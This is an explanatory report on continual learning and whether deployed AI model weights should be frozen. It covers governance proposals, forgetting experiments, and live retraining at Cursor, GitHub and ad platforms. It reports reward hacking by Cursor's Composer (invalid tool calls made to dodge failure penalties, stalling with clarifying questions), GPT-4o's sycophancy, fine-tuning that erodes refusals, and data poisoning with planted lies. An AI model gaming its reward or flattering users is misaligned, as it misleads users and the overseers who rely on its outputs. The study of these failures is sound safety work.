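Explicit proposals for a frozen-weight norm are rare. Some researchers warn that safety methods assume fixed weights, but most of them expect the weights to change and want new methods. Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to put learning systems through simulated histories before release, then forecast how each system will develop. Goemans and colleagues would keep model testing but add rules for whole systems, the companies that provide them, and cloud services.

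The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative comes closest to proposing a freeze. Its list of possible responses includes making deployed models "stay within some measurable distance of their evaluated state". A freeze is the strictest version of that rule, with the distance set at zero. The other responses on the list are logging what a model has learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts that don't, and continuing certification after release.

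Wilf-Townsend doesn't recommend a freeze either. He says regulators may come to want rules on "the ways that model developers allow their models to change", which could mean anything from record-keeping to a ban. He mainly warns that existing laws treat a model as a finished product. Some, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, which becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities if the model keeps learning afterwards.

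The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, and its draft treaty would limit updates to deployed models' weights without banning them outright. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its limits would cover weight-based continual learning. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or above 10²³ for further training of existing models. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

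Training runs below 10²² operations need no approval. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment, so a company could train a model of 100 billion weights on about 17 billion fragments of its users' conversations without approval. The definition of a training run also leaves unclear whether a year of nightly updates counts as one run or 365. Compared with a frozen-weight norm, the draft is much stricter about building new models but more permissive about small changes to deployed ones. It would also restrict research that significantly advances general-purpose training methods, and this restriction might well cover the kind of learning that Patel wants.

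Some safety researchers hope that companies, without freezing all models, will at least not offer the public any model whose learning has no limit and leaves no readable record. Companies could still use such models internally and release fixed snapshots after testing them. This is nearly the release rule for those models, but so far it is only a hope about how companies will behave, with no agreed standard for the tests and nobody to check them.

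## Controlled experiments: what weight updates add and what they damage

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly support both sides of the argument. Patel and Byrnes's view implies that a model whose weights change should learn things that the same model can't learn from notes, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's view implies that it should also lose some of the behaviour that testers approved. Most of the evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, which are far smaller than the largest ones companies sell.

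The widest comparison, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), comes from researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere. They tested eight ways of updating a model, grouped into four families, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

| Family | Method | What it does | Base weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GEPA | Rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best | Fixed |
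| Prompting | ACE | Edits a written playbook of advice | Fixed |
| Context compression | Cartridges | Trains a small block of stored internal state, which the model loads before each request | Fixed |
| Context compression | In-place TTT | Adjusts some layers while the model reads an input, then resets them | Change briefly |
| Supervised training | SFT | Trains on correct answers (plain fine-tuning) | Change |
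| Supervised training | SDFT | Trains on new material while pulling the model towards its own earlier outputs (self-distillation) | Change |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | Generates several answers and trains towards those that beat the group's average | Change |
| Reinforcement learning | SDPO | Trains towards the model's better answers and away from its worse ones | Change |

### Measuring what a model gains and loses

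The researchers train a model on K tasks, one at a time, and test it on all K after each stage. The scores form a forgetting matrix, where R(i, j) is the score on task j after stage i and row 0 holds the scores from before the first stage. Two averages summarise the matrix.

Backward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] × the sum of R(K, k) − R(k, k), for k = 1 to K − 1

Forward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] × the sum of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), for k = 2 to K

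Backward transfer is the model's final score on each earlier task minus its score just after learning that task, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps the model on a task it hasn't trained on yet.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| After training on task 1 | 60 | 53 | 31 |
| After training on task 2 | 55 | 70 | 35 |
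| After training on task 3 | 50 | 64 | 65 |

Task 1 falls from 60 to 50 and task 2 from 70 to 64, so backward transfer is (−10 − 6)/2 = −8. Task 2 had risen from 50 to 53 before its own training stage, and task 3 from 30 to 35 before its own, so forward transfer is (3 + 5)/2 = 4.

A model that never learns scores zero on both measures. Its backward transfer is therefore better than the −8 in the example, even though the trained model ends with a higher score than it started with on every task. An employer choosing between the two models would care more about the last row of the matrix than about either average.

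### New subjects

One of the Berkeley tests taught the model in three stages, with 500 training examples each: calling software tools, then answering questions about company finances, then answering biology questions. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern slightly less severely. SDFT did best and was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects. SDPO also finished above its starting scores in finance and biology. Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or declined.

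This supports Patel's view that written instructions are a poor substitute for learning, but the test put the written methods at a disadvantage they wouldn't have in real use, because each had to carry a single text from one subject to the next. A company could save its finance instructions before starting on biology and load whichever set a request needs. It could also save a checkpoint for each subject, but running several 8-billion-weight models costs far more than storing several pages of text.

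Some of the apparent forgetting may also be a formatting problem. Each subject required its own answer format, so a model that put the right financial figure inside the tags it had learned for biology would score zero on that question. The test sets were also small. With 50 tool-use questions, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only the large differences between methods mean much.

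### Changed facts

For the next test, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected facts that had changed. In each of three stages, the model trained on 500 changes. It then answered questions about 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same.

GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, the best method for new subjects, did badly here, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO beat the untrained model on changed facts by 1.6 points on average and 6.2 points at most, without a comparable drop on unchanged facts.

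Most of the damage disappeared when the researchers cleaned their data. Many of the Wikipedia edits had changed only formatting or the order of a list, so the model had been training on supposedly new facts that hadn't changed. An appendix repeats the test without those edits and gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. In that test, SDFT preserved the unchanged facts but didn't learn the changed ones. Only GRPO and SDPO clearly improved, to about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The main text calls the original failure "catastrophic memorizing", but the cleaned test is better evidence, and it shows small gains with little harm.

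Even those gains are hard to interpret. The paper lists the 50 test facts separately from the 500 training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, a model could hardly have learned the answers in training, because learning the name of one town's new mayor doesn't help it name another's. GEPA also had an advantage because it chose its instructions by their scores on a validation set of changed facts.

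The larger gap is that none of the eight methods uses retrieval, in which software finds the relevant document and puts it in the model's context. Retrieval is the obvious way to keep a frozen model current. Given the current Wikipedia article, the model would probably have answered many more of these questions than it did with any of the eight methods, so the test is weak evidence that keeping a model current requires changing its weights.

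### Weak signals and tasks with several steps

The case for training is stronger when the model can learn little from any single example. In another Berkeley test, the model used American companies' annual reports to predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on about 500 reports a year from 2015 to 2020, in chronological order. Before training, its predictions were no better than chance.

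SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, while its accuracy on earlier years stayed near 50%. GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting later years, and GEPA filled its instructions with general advice about reading accounts. GRPO also got worse, because its rewards could reinforce bad predictions, since share prices often move for reasons unrelated to the report.

But Cartridges, which never changes the base weights, was the most stable method in this test, scoring between 55% and 58% on both earlier and later years throughout. Here, training on examples worked better than writing advice, and training a small attachment was enough.

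The 62% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 held-out reports, all from 2020, the one year left to predict after a model has trained on reports up to 2019. Guessing by coin flip would get at least 31 of the 50 (62%) right about 6% of the time.

The last test gave agents chains of tasks in working web applications. In Gmail, for example, an agent had to create a label, rename it, and apply it to a specific email. A program checked the application's state after each step rather than relying on the agent's report. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised that of an 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40%. On single-step tasks, the fine-tuned smaller model reached 60%, beating the larger model both with and without the playbook.

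The two results can't be compared fairly. For three-step chains, the small model trained on recordings of 1,224 successful runs by a larger model, while ACE built each playbook from 25 to 30 chains and had no separate test set. The fine-tuning also trained an adapter and left the base weights unchanged. The experiment mainly shows that a small model can copy a better one, which doesn't help a company whose model is already the best available. Both methods did poorly on longer chains, and the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of those with ten steps.

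### How training choices affect forgetting

How hard a developer trains a model can matter as much as the method. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) compares plain fine-tuning with self-distillation, with the settings for each chosen to keep old abilities as well as add new ones. Under those settings, plain fine-tuning did about as well as self-distillation. Training for the last gains on a new task caused severe forgetting with either method.

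That makes SDFT's lead in the Berkeley comparison less convincing. In the new-subjects and share-price tests, the researchers trained SFT with a learning rate (the size of each training step) one-tenth of SDFT's, because larger steps made the model collapse. SFT's poor results may be due more to those settings than to a general weakness of plain fine-tuning.

Developers can also limit forgetting by training fewer weights, for example with adapters. Earlier work cited in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) reports that adapters learn less than full fine-tuning but also forget less. Models trained with adapters can still forget a great deal. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) measured backward transfer in a Llama model on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted by what the customer wants. With an adapter, backward transfer was −86 points at the model's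 output, but only between −1 and −4 when simple nearest-neighbour classifiers were applied to the model's internal states. The internal states still distinguished the old kinds of question, but the model no longer gave them the right labels.

This agrees with the earlier finding in *A Deafening Silence* that forgetting is concentrated near the output. The location matters to developers because a fault in one part of the network may be easier to repair.

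Any part of a system that keeps learning can lose what it learned before, even if the model's weights are fixed. In the same study, prompt tuning, which trains only a short prefix to the model's input, also lost 19 points on Banking77 and about 50 on each of two other collections.

### Looking facts up instead

The main advantage of storing a fact in the weights is that the model can use it without finding or reading anything. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that this knowledge takes up no space in the context window. The drawbacks are that a single fact is hard to remove and that each update adds to what the same weights have to hold.

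*SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a Bosch retrieval system for equipment maintenance. The system matches a new fault against graphs of past maintenance events and supplements the matches with an ordinary document search. In a trial, experts' ratings of its answers rose from 44.9% to 84.1%, and the share of searches that found the right material rose from 61.5% to 96.2%. The system then ran on a production line for eight months and handled more than 10,000 interactions, with a confirmed error rate of 3.75%.

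The true error rate could be higher, because an answer counts as an error only if somebody confirmed that it was wrong. The system's developers have not yet run their planned controlled study of which components account for the improvement. The case shows that looking things up can be good enough for daily factory work, but it doesn't show that this works better than training, because Bosch didn't test the system against a model retrained on the same records.

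### Loss of safety training

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as another case of catastrophic forgetting and tests whether the usual remedies work.

Researchers used 10,000 safety examples to train LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests. Then they trained it on a customer's task and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. One remedy, called DER, stores some of the safety examples together with the output scores the model gave them before the new training. During the new training, DER penalises the model for moving away from those scores.

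| Training on the customer's task | School maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data, plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Harmless data, with DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| One-tenth harmful data, plain fine-tuning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| One-tenth harmful data, with DER | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

After training on school maths problems, the model complied with two-thirds of harmful requests, compared with 6.2% after training on film reviews. The maths problems had nothing to do with crime, so a developer can't judge the risk by checking the data for harmful content and has to test the model after training.

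DER prevented nearly all of the loss with few examples. It added 250 safety examples to the customer's 5,000 maths examples. When one-tenth of the maths data was harmful, cutting the 250 to 50 raised the compliance rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. DER slightly reduced ability, as the maths score after harmless training was 22.0% with it and 24.8% without it. The larger drawback was unnecessary refusals. With DER, a model trained on the partly harmful maths data refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 1.3% without DER.

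Another remedy, A-GEM, applies the slope calculation behind catastrophic forgetting directly. Let g be the list of slopes for the customer's data and s the list for stored safety examples. If g · s is negative, a training step on the customer's data would make the safety error worse, so A-GEM replaces g with

g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

where ‖s‖² is s · s. Multiplying out gives g′ · s = 0, which means that the step leaves the safety error unchanged, to a first approximation. On harmless data this kept compliance below 2% for all three tasks. But when one-tenth of the data was harmful, compliance rose to 16.6% for maths, because the new examples were teaching the opposite of the stored ones.

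A third remedy, LwF, caused few unnecessary refusals but failed suddenly as the share of harmful data rose. Compliance was 2.7% when one-tenth of the maths data was harmful and 55.6% when one-fifth was, so a developer who had tested only the lower share would have thought the method safe.

Alssum and colleagues' results support the testing argument for freezing, since one round of harmless training invalidated an earlier safety test. They also weaken the case for a complete ban on updates, because a developer who keeps the safety examples can prevent most of the loss of safety. An automated check will reveal within minutes that a model complies with two-thirds of harmful requests, so even a lenient frozen-weight norm should stop that version from reaching customers.

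### Learning false claims

A false fact is much harder to catch. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), who both work at the company caaise, tested models that keep learning from what people tell them, as an assistant might at a university whose regulations keep changing. The models had only 1.5 to 3 billion weights and learned through adapters.

Some continual-learning methods save effort by training only on surprising inputs. For a question x with a claimed answer y made of |y| fragments, surprise is

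s = −(1/|y|) × the sum of log p(yₜ | x, earlier fragments of y)

where p is the probability the model gave each fragment. Metales and Grabenheinrich trained on any claim with s above 1, which means that the model had given its fragments an average (geometric mean) probability below about 37%. The rule skips what the model already knows, but it has an obvious weakness. If a model correctly expects one answer, a lie about it is bound to be surprising.

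The models learned from a mixture of true facts about invented people, lies about those people, and lies about real facts that the models already knew. When the surprise rule selected the claims to learn, the models absorbed 84% to 93% of all the lies and 99% to 100% of those about known facts. Most of this came from learning claims without checking them, since the model still absorbed 89% of the lies about known facts when the researchers picked the same number of claims at random from each batch.

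When 30% of the claims were lies, the model trained with the surprise rule also lost 7% of a set of old facts that did not appear in training. The model lost only 2% when a perfect checker removed every lie first. The difference is probably because overwriting a known fact disturbs others nearby.

Metales and Grabenheinrich tried to catch the lies by testing the model on unrelated facts after each update and cancelling the update if the answers had become worse. The test barely changed the share of lies in what the model learned. When a checker with 70% accuracy screened the claims, the share was 14.7% with the test and 15.3% without it. A lie about one person hardly affects answers about anything else, so a test of unrelated knowledge doesn't detect it. If a frozen-weight norm relied on general benchmarks, they would miss a planted falsehood for the same reason, although the delay before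 release would give people time to examine the training data.

Checking each claim before training works better, but the checker limits how much the model can learn. As the checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved only about 1% of the lies, but it also rejected almost every true claim that came without a source, and the model learned 51% of the new facts instead of 86%. A different filter, which held back claims that contradicted the original model's beliefs, stopped many lies but also blocked about three-quarters of genuine updates, because those contradict the model's beliefs too.

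Letting trusted sources override that filter recovered genuine updates in proportion to how many had a source. The override lowered accuracy on old facts by three to four points compared with the stricter filter. It also depended on sources that an attacker couldn't forge. When attackers planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the combined system accepted more lies than the checker alone.

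A model's recall of facts learned this way also depended on how the question was worded. It stated 71% to 79% of the new facts when the question used the training wording, but only about 40% when it was paraphrased. Metales and Grabenheinrich recommend retrieval for facts that change often, need a traceable source or might have to be deleted, reserving weight updates for stable facts in constant use. They add that a poisoned document store also misleads a model. But an operator can remove a false document once someone finds it.

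### Larger models and longer sequences

The experiments agree most clearly that adding facts is usually a poor reason to change the weights. Training looks more useful for skills that are hard to write down and that a model learns from many examples, such as operating an unfamiliar application. Even so, Cartridges and the web agent's adapter leave the base model fixed. None of these experiments tests Byrnes's claim that a model needs new weights to build up a new field of understanding.

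These results are also consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that replaying old material protects old abilities. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, replaying 250 stored examples preserved most refusals. In the stream of claims, the model that trained on everything without replay learned 19% of the new facts. The model trained with the surprise rule learned 80%, but it used both replay and weight averaging over time.

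These results may not hold for the models companies sell. Larger models are generally better at following long instructions, which should help notes and retrieval. The Berkeley researchers warn that their rankings could change with model size or with a model that reasons before it answers. Commercial models also get far more safety training than the 10,000 examples in Alssum and colleagues' experiment. That might make their refusals harder to erode, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

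The sequences were short too. The Berkeley tests had three to six stages, most with about 16 training steps in each, while a company that updates every five hours makes about 1,750 updates a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each update preserves 99.9% of some ability and nothing repairs the loss. After a year the model keeps

0.999¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 17%

of that ability, although no test with 50 questions could detect the damage from a single update. A developer who replays old material might avoid this decline completely. To find out, someone would have to follow one model through hundreds of updates and keep testing the abilities that nobody was training, which live A/B tests of what users prefer don't do.

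## Products that retrain on their users' behaviour

Cursor, a coding-assistant company, retrains models several times a day while programmers are using them. Its engineers have published their methods for two models: Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which amounts to more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). The model shows a suggestion if it is confident enough, and the user presses the Tab key to accept it. Wrong suggestions break the user's concentration, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

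GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, once used a filter to decide which suggestions to show. A programmer who examined its software in 2022 found a second, much simpler model that scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to teach Tab itself when not to make a suggestion.

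Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises its reward will make suggestions above that threshold and show nothing below it. With a reward of a for acceptance and a penalty of b for rejection, the threshold is b/(a + b), so Cursor can make Tab suggest more or less often by changing these two numbers. Tab's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

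The training program makes rewarded choices more likely and penalised ones less likely. It works out how to change the weights θ from

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

where J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model does, π is the probability that it does so, and R is the reward. E stands for an average over the actions of the current model, which is why the method needs fresh data. Once an update has changed θ, the stored acceptances and rejections describe the choices of the previous model. If the update taught Tab to stop offering a certain kind of edit, for example, the old data would be full of rejections of that edit and might contain nothing about the suggestions that replaced it.

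Cursor has to release each new checkpoint, wait for users to respond, and train again. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. If the old acceptance rate had been 30%, the number of rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 30%.

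This method needs fresh data from the current model, which makes it hard, but perhaps not impossible, to combine with a frozen-weight norm. The data needn't come from every user, so Cursor could try new checkpoints on volunteers and leave everybody else on a tested release. Volunteers making up one per cent of Tab's traffic would supply more than 300,000 requests in two hours. Jain doesn't say how many requests each training step needs, so it is unclear whether that would be enough.

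### Composer's five-hour cycle

Coding agents usually learn in simulated projects. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor had added training on live use because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers.

Each cycle starts with people using the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how they respond to its output, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. The training program then adjusts all the model's weights. Before deploying the new version, Cursor tests it for significant drops in performance. The tests include CursorBench, a benchmark drawn from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

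Composer therefore follows a lenient version of the release rule, but its tests mostly measure how well the model programs. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists other tests, which cover ambiguous requests, following instructions, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions. None of these would show that a model had become more willing to write malware, the kind of change the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative fears.

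Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare results between groups of users given different versions. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many users took part or how many updates the gains required. The first two measures also seem close to the feedback used in training, so they are weaker evidence than an independent measure, such as how often the code later needed repair.

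### Two loopholes in the reward

Models can sometimes earn more reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer learned to do this in two ways.

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. If success scored 1 and failure scored −1, a real attempt with a chance of success q would have an expected score of 2q − 1, so an invalid call, which scored zero, would be the better choice whenever q was below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

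The other loophole was that the reward didn't penalize Composer for code it didn't write. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Users want some questions, but nothing in the reward limited how many Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

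In both cases the model had learned to choose an option with zero reward to avoid a likely penalty. Tab does the same when it shows no suggestion, but Cursor intended that. The habit of asking questions is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests before deployment. Cursor found it by monitoring the model, so checkpoints with the habit had presumably passed their tests.

Reward hacking also happens without live training. During Composer 2's simulated training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times used only the terminal. But a developer who trains offline has a chance to find such behaviour before releasing the model.

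Jackson and colleagues reply that live training makes reward hacking harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users trying to get something done will object. Each objection helps Cursor correct the reward. This is a good argument when users can see the fault. A programmer will soon notice an assistant that asks questions instead of editing, but may not notice that an edit has introduced a security hole.

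### Copilot's versioned releases

Copilot improved with much less frequent updates. Between April and November 2025, GitHub released three new versions of the model behind next edit suggestions, Copilot's closest equivalent to Tab. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month, tests them offline, has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft try them, and then A/B tests the most promising with a small share of users. Nearly thirty candidates over the summer failed to beat the May version, so users kept that one until November.

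GitHub didn't need a constant supply of fresh customer data. It first tried training the model on pull requests, which are finished changes submitted for review, but the result was too cautious, partly because finished changes don't show how people edit along the way. Recordings of edits by volunteers inside the company worked better. GitHub later added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions.

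The table compares each version with the one it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two changes together to estimate the change in the number of suggestions users accepted.

| Version | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
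| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |

Copilot's November release changed these numbers about as much as Tab's new model did, without any updates during the day. GitHub also improved a separate model that completes code at the cursor. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that this model has a 12% higher acceptance rate, 20% more characters that users accepted and kept, and 35% lower latency. It also warns that acceptance rate alone is a poor target, because a model can raise it by making many short, easy suggestions. An early version of the model also showed reward hacking, adding too many comments because the reward favoured longer completions.

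Neither company's figures isolate the value of frequent updating. Cursor's new Tab model differed from its predecessor in both what it learned from and how often it was updated. GitHub changed the training data, prompts, architecture and speed together, and a faster suggestion is more likely to appear before the user has typed the edit. The companies also started from different models and serve different users. To measure the value of frequency alone, Cursor would have to update one copy of a model every two hours and another every few months, using the same reward for both.

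Cursor's results suggest that most of Composer's progress came from ordinary training between versions. Kimi K2.5, the open model on which Cursor built Composer 2, scored 36.0% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* credits the improvement over Kimi to further pre-training, mostly on code, and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. The gains from live training were measured differently, in A/B tests, so we can't calculate how much each method contributed. Cursor evidently still considers live training worthwhile, since *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes improved checkpoints several times a day.

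### Recommendation and advertising systems

Companies that recommend videos or place advertisements have retrained on users' behaviour for much longer, and some of their researchers have measured how much predictions suffer when retraining is delayed. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes models trained on one day's clicks and tested on the six days that followed. Their predictions got worse as the training data aged, and moving from weekly to daily retraining reduced the error by about 1%. Combining two types of model helped more than using fresher data, improving predictions by more than 3%.

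ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has shortened the interval between updates to minutes. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe the company's system and a test on a public dataset of ad clicks. They trained a model on five days of data, then updated it at different intervals as they moved through the next two days in order. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

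| Update interval | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| No updates | about 79.4% |
| 5 hours | 79.66% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% |

Updating every five hours captured nearly two-thirds of the gain from updating every half hour, and updating every half hour instead of every hour added almost nothing. In a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The gap between this result and the first test's is so large that something besides the update interval probably contributed. The comparison model may have been old, but the paper doesn't give its age.

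Most of Monolith's weights are embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one user, one video or some other item. ByteDance sends changed embeddings to the live system every few minutes or faster. It updates the neural network that combines them only once a day, and has seen no obvious loss from the delay. A user's embedding is rather like a record about that user, so a language model could keep much of the same information in external memory.

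The ByteDance researchers think language patterns barely change over centuries, while a user's interests can change within a minute. They exaggerate how stable language is, and coding assistants also have to keep up with new software libraries. Even so, results from recommenders probably overstate how much a language model would lose by staying fixed until its next release.

Engineers are still trying to reduce the delay in updating recommender systems. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more than 10% of the embedding weights in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. Copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte table to the machines that serve users can take over 26 minutes, so those machines always run partly outdated weights. In their tests, leaving a model without updates lowered AUC by 0.19%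 to 2.24%. They propose training small adapters on the serving machines, which would make updates take effect in less than a second but leave no time to test them before they reached users.

Yandex, the Russian search company, gets much of its fresh information from the model's input instead. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model that summarises each user's history in advance and a small one that combines the stored summary with the user's latest actions. In live tests, this raised revenue by 2.26% from search advertising and by 0.43% from Yandex's wider advertising network. The summaries can be days old without much harm, but the weights become outdated, and a six-month-old checkpoint lost 3.40 points of the model's gain. This is a reason to retrain a few times a year, but it isn't evidence on whether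 retraining every few hours would be better still.

Newer data can also make a model worse. *Trinity* (2026) describes a recommender for new users, whose behaviour changes so much that a day's data can be misleading. Its developers replace the deployed checkpoint with a newly trained one only if the new one ranks items better and its predicted click rates remain close enough to the real ones. Similarly, a new version of Composer is not deployed if it fails a test.

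A frozen-weight norm that covered recommenders would therefore measurably reduce their accuracy, and even a small loss is expensive for a large advertising business. Its drafters would probably have to exempt these systems or treat embeddings as stored data.

### When users reward the wrong behaviour

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist messages. Microsoft apologised for "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but, according to the BBC's *Tay*, didn't explain the vulnerability. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then added their phrases to its vocabulary. A program can repeat a phrase without learning anything, so Tay is weak evidence about the dangers of learning from users.

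OpenAI has explained its GPT-4o update of April 2025 in much more detail. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a combination of changes. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy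 in check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes the model more flattering even though OpenAI still rewards quality.

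Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results are good.

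The release rule wouldn't have prevented this, because OpenAI had trained and tested a separate version before releasing it. The data rule would have kept the ratings out of the reward. The case also weakens Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users expose reward hacking, because the users rewarded the fault. Their argument is more convincing for code, which either runs or doesn't, than for personal advice, where users may not recognise flattery.

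Keeping the earlier version fixed made the repair easier because OpenAI knew which model to restore. On a five-hour cycle, about 19 new versions could have gone out in the four days before the rollback began. If the flattery had grown a little with each one, a tester comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one might not have noticed. A company that updates this often could compare every checkpoint with a fixed older version, but it would still have to think to test for flattery.

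## Periodic retraining and versioned releases

Most large developers release a new version of a model every few weeks or months, a middle course between freezing it for good and updating it several times a day. Anything they learn from users doesn't reach the deployed model until the next release.

### From use to a new version

A developer starts with records of how people use the current model, including their complaints, which can become tests for the next version. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, includes a test of factual accuracy on cases that users had flagged.

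*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to train the next version of a model. The developer can continue training from the old version's weights, or train new weights and carry over only the data and methods. Continuing risks catastrophic forgetting. Starting again avoids that risk, but the new version may lack some of the old one's good behaviors.

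The developer then tests the candidate. OpenAI's tests for Astra covered harmful requests, attempts to talk the model out of its refusals, instructions hidden in material the model reads, and deception of users. OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also evaluated the model.

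These tests sometimes change what OpenAI releases. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Users kept the older Astra until GPT-6.2 replaced it in November.

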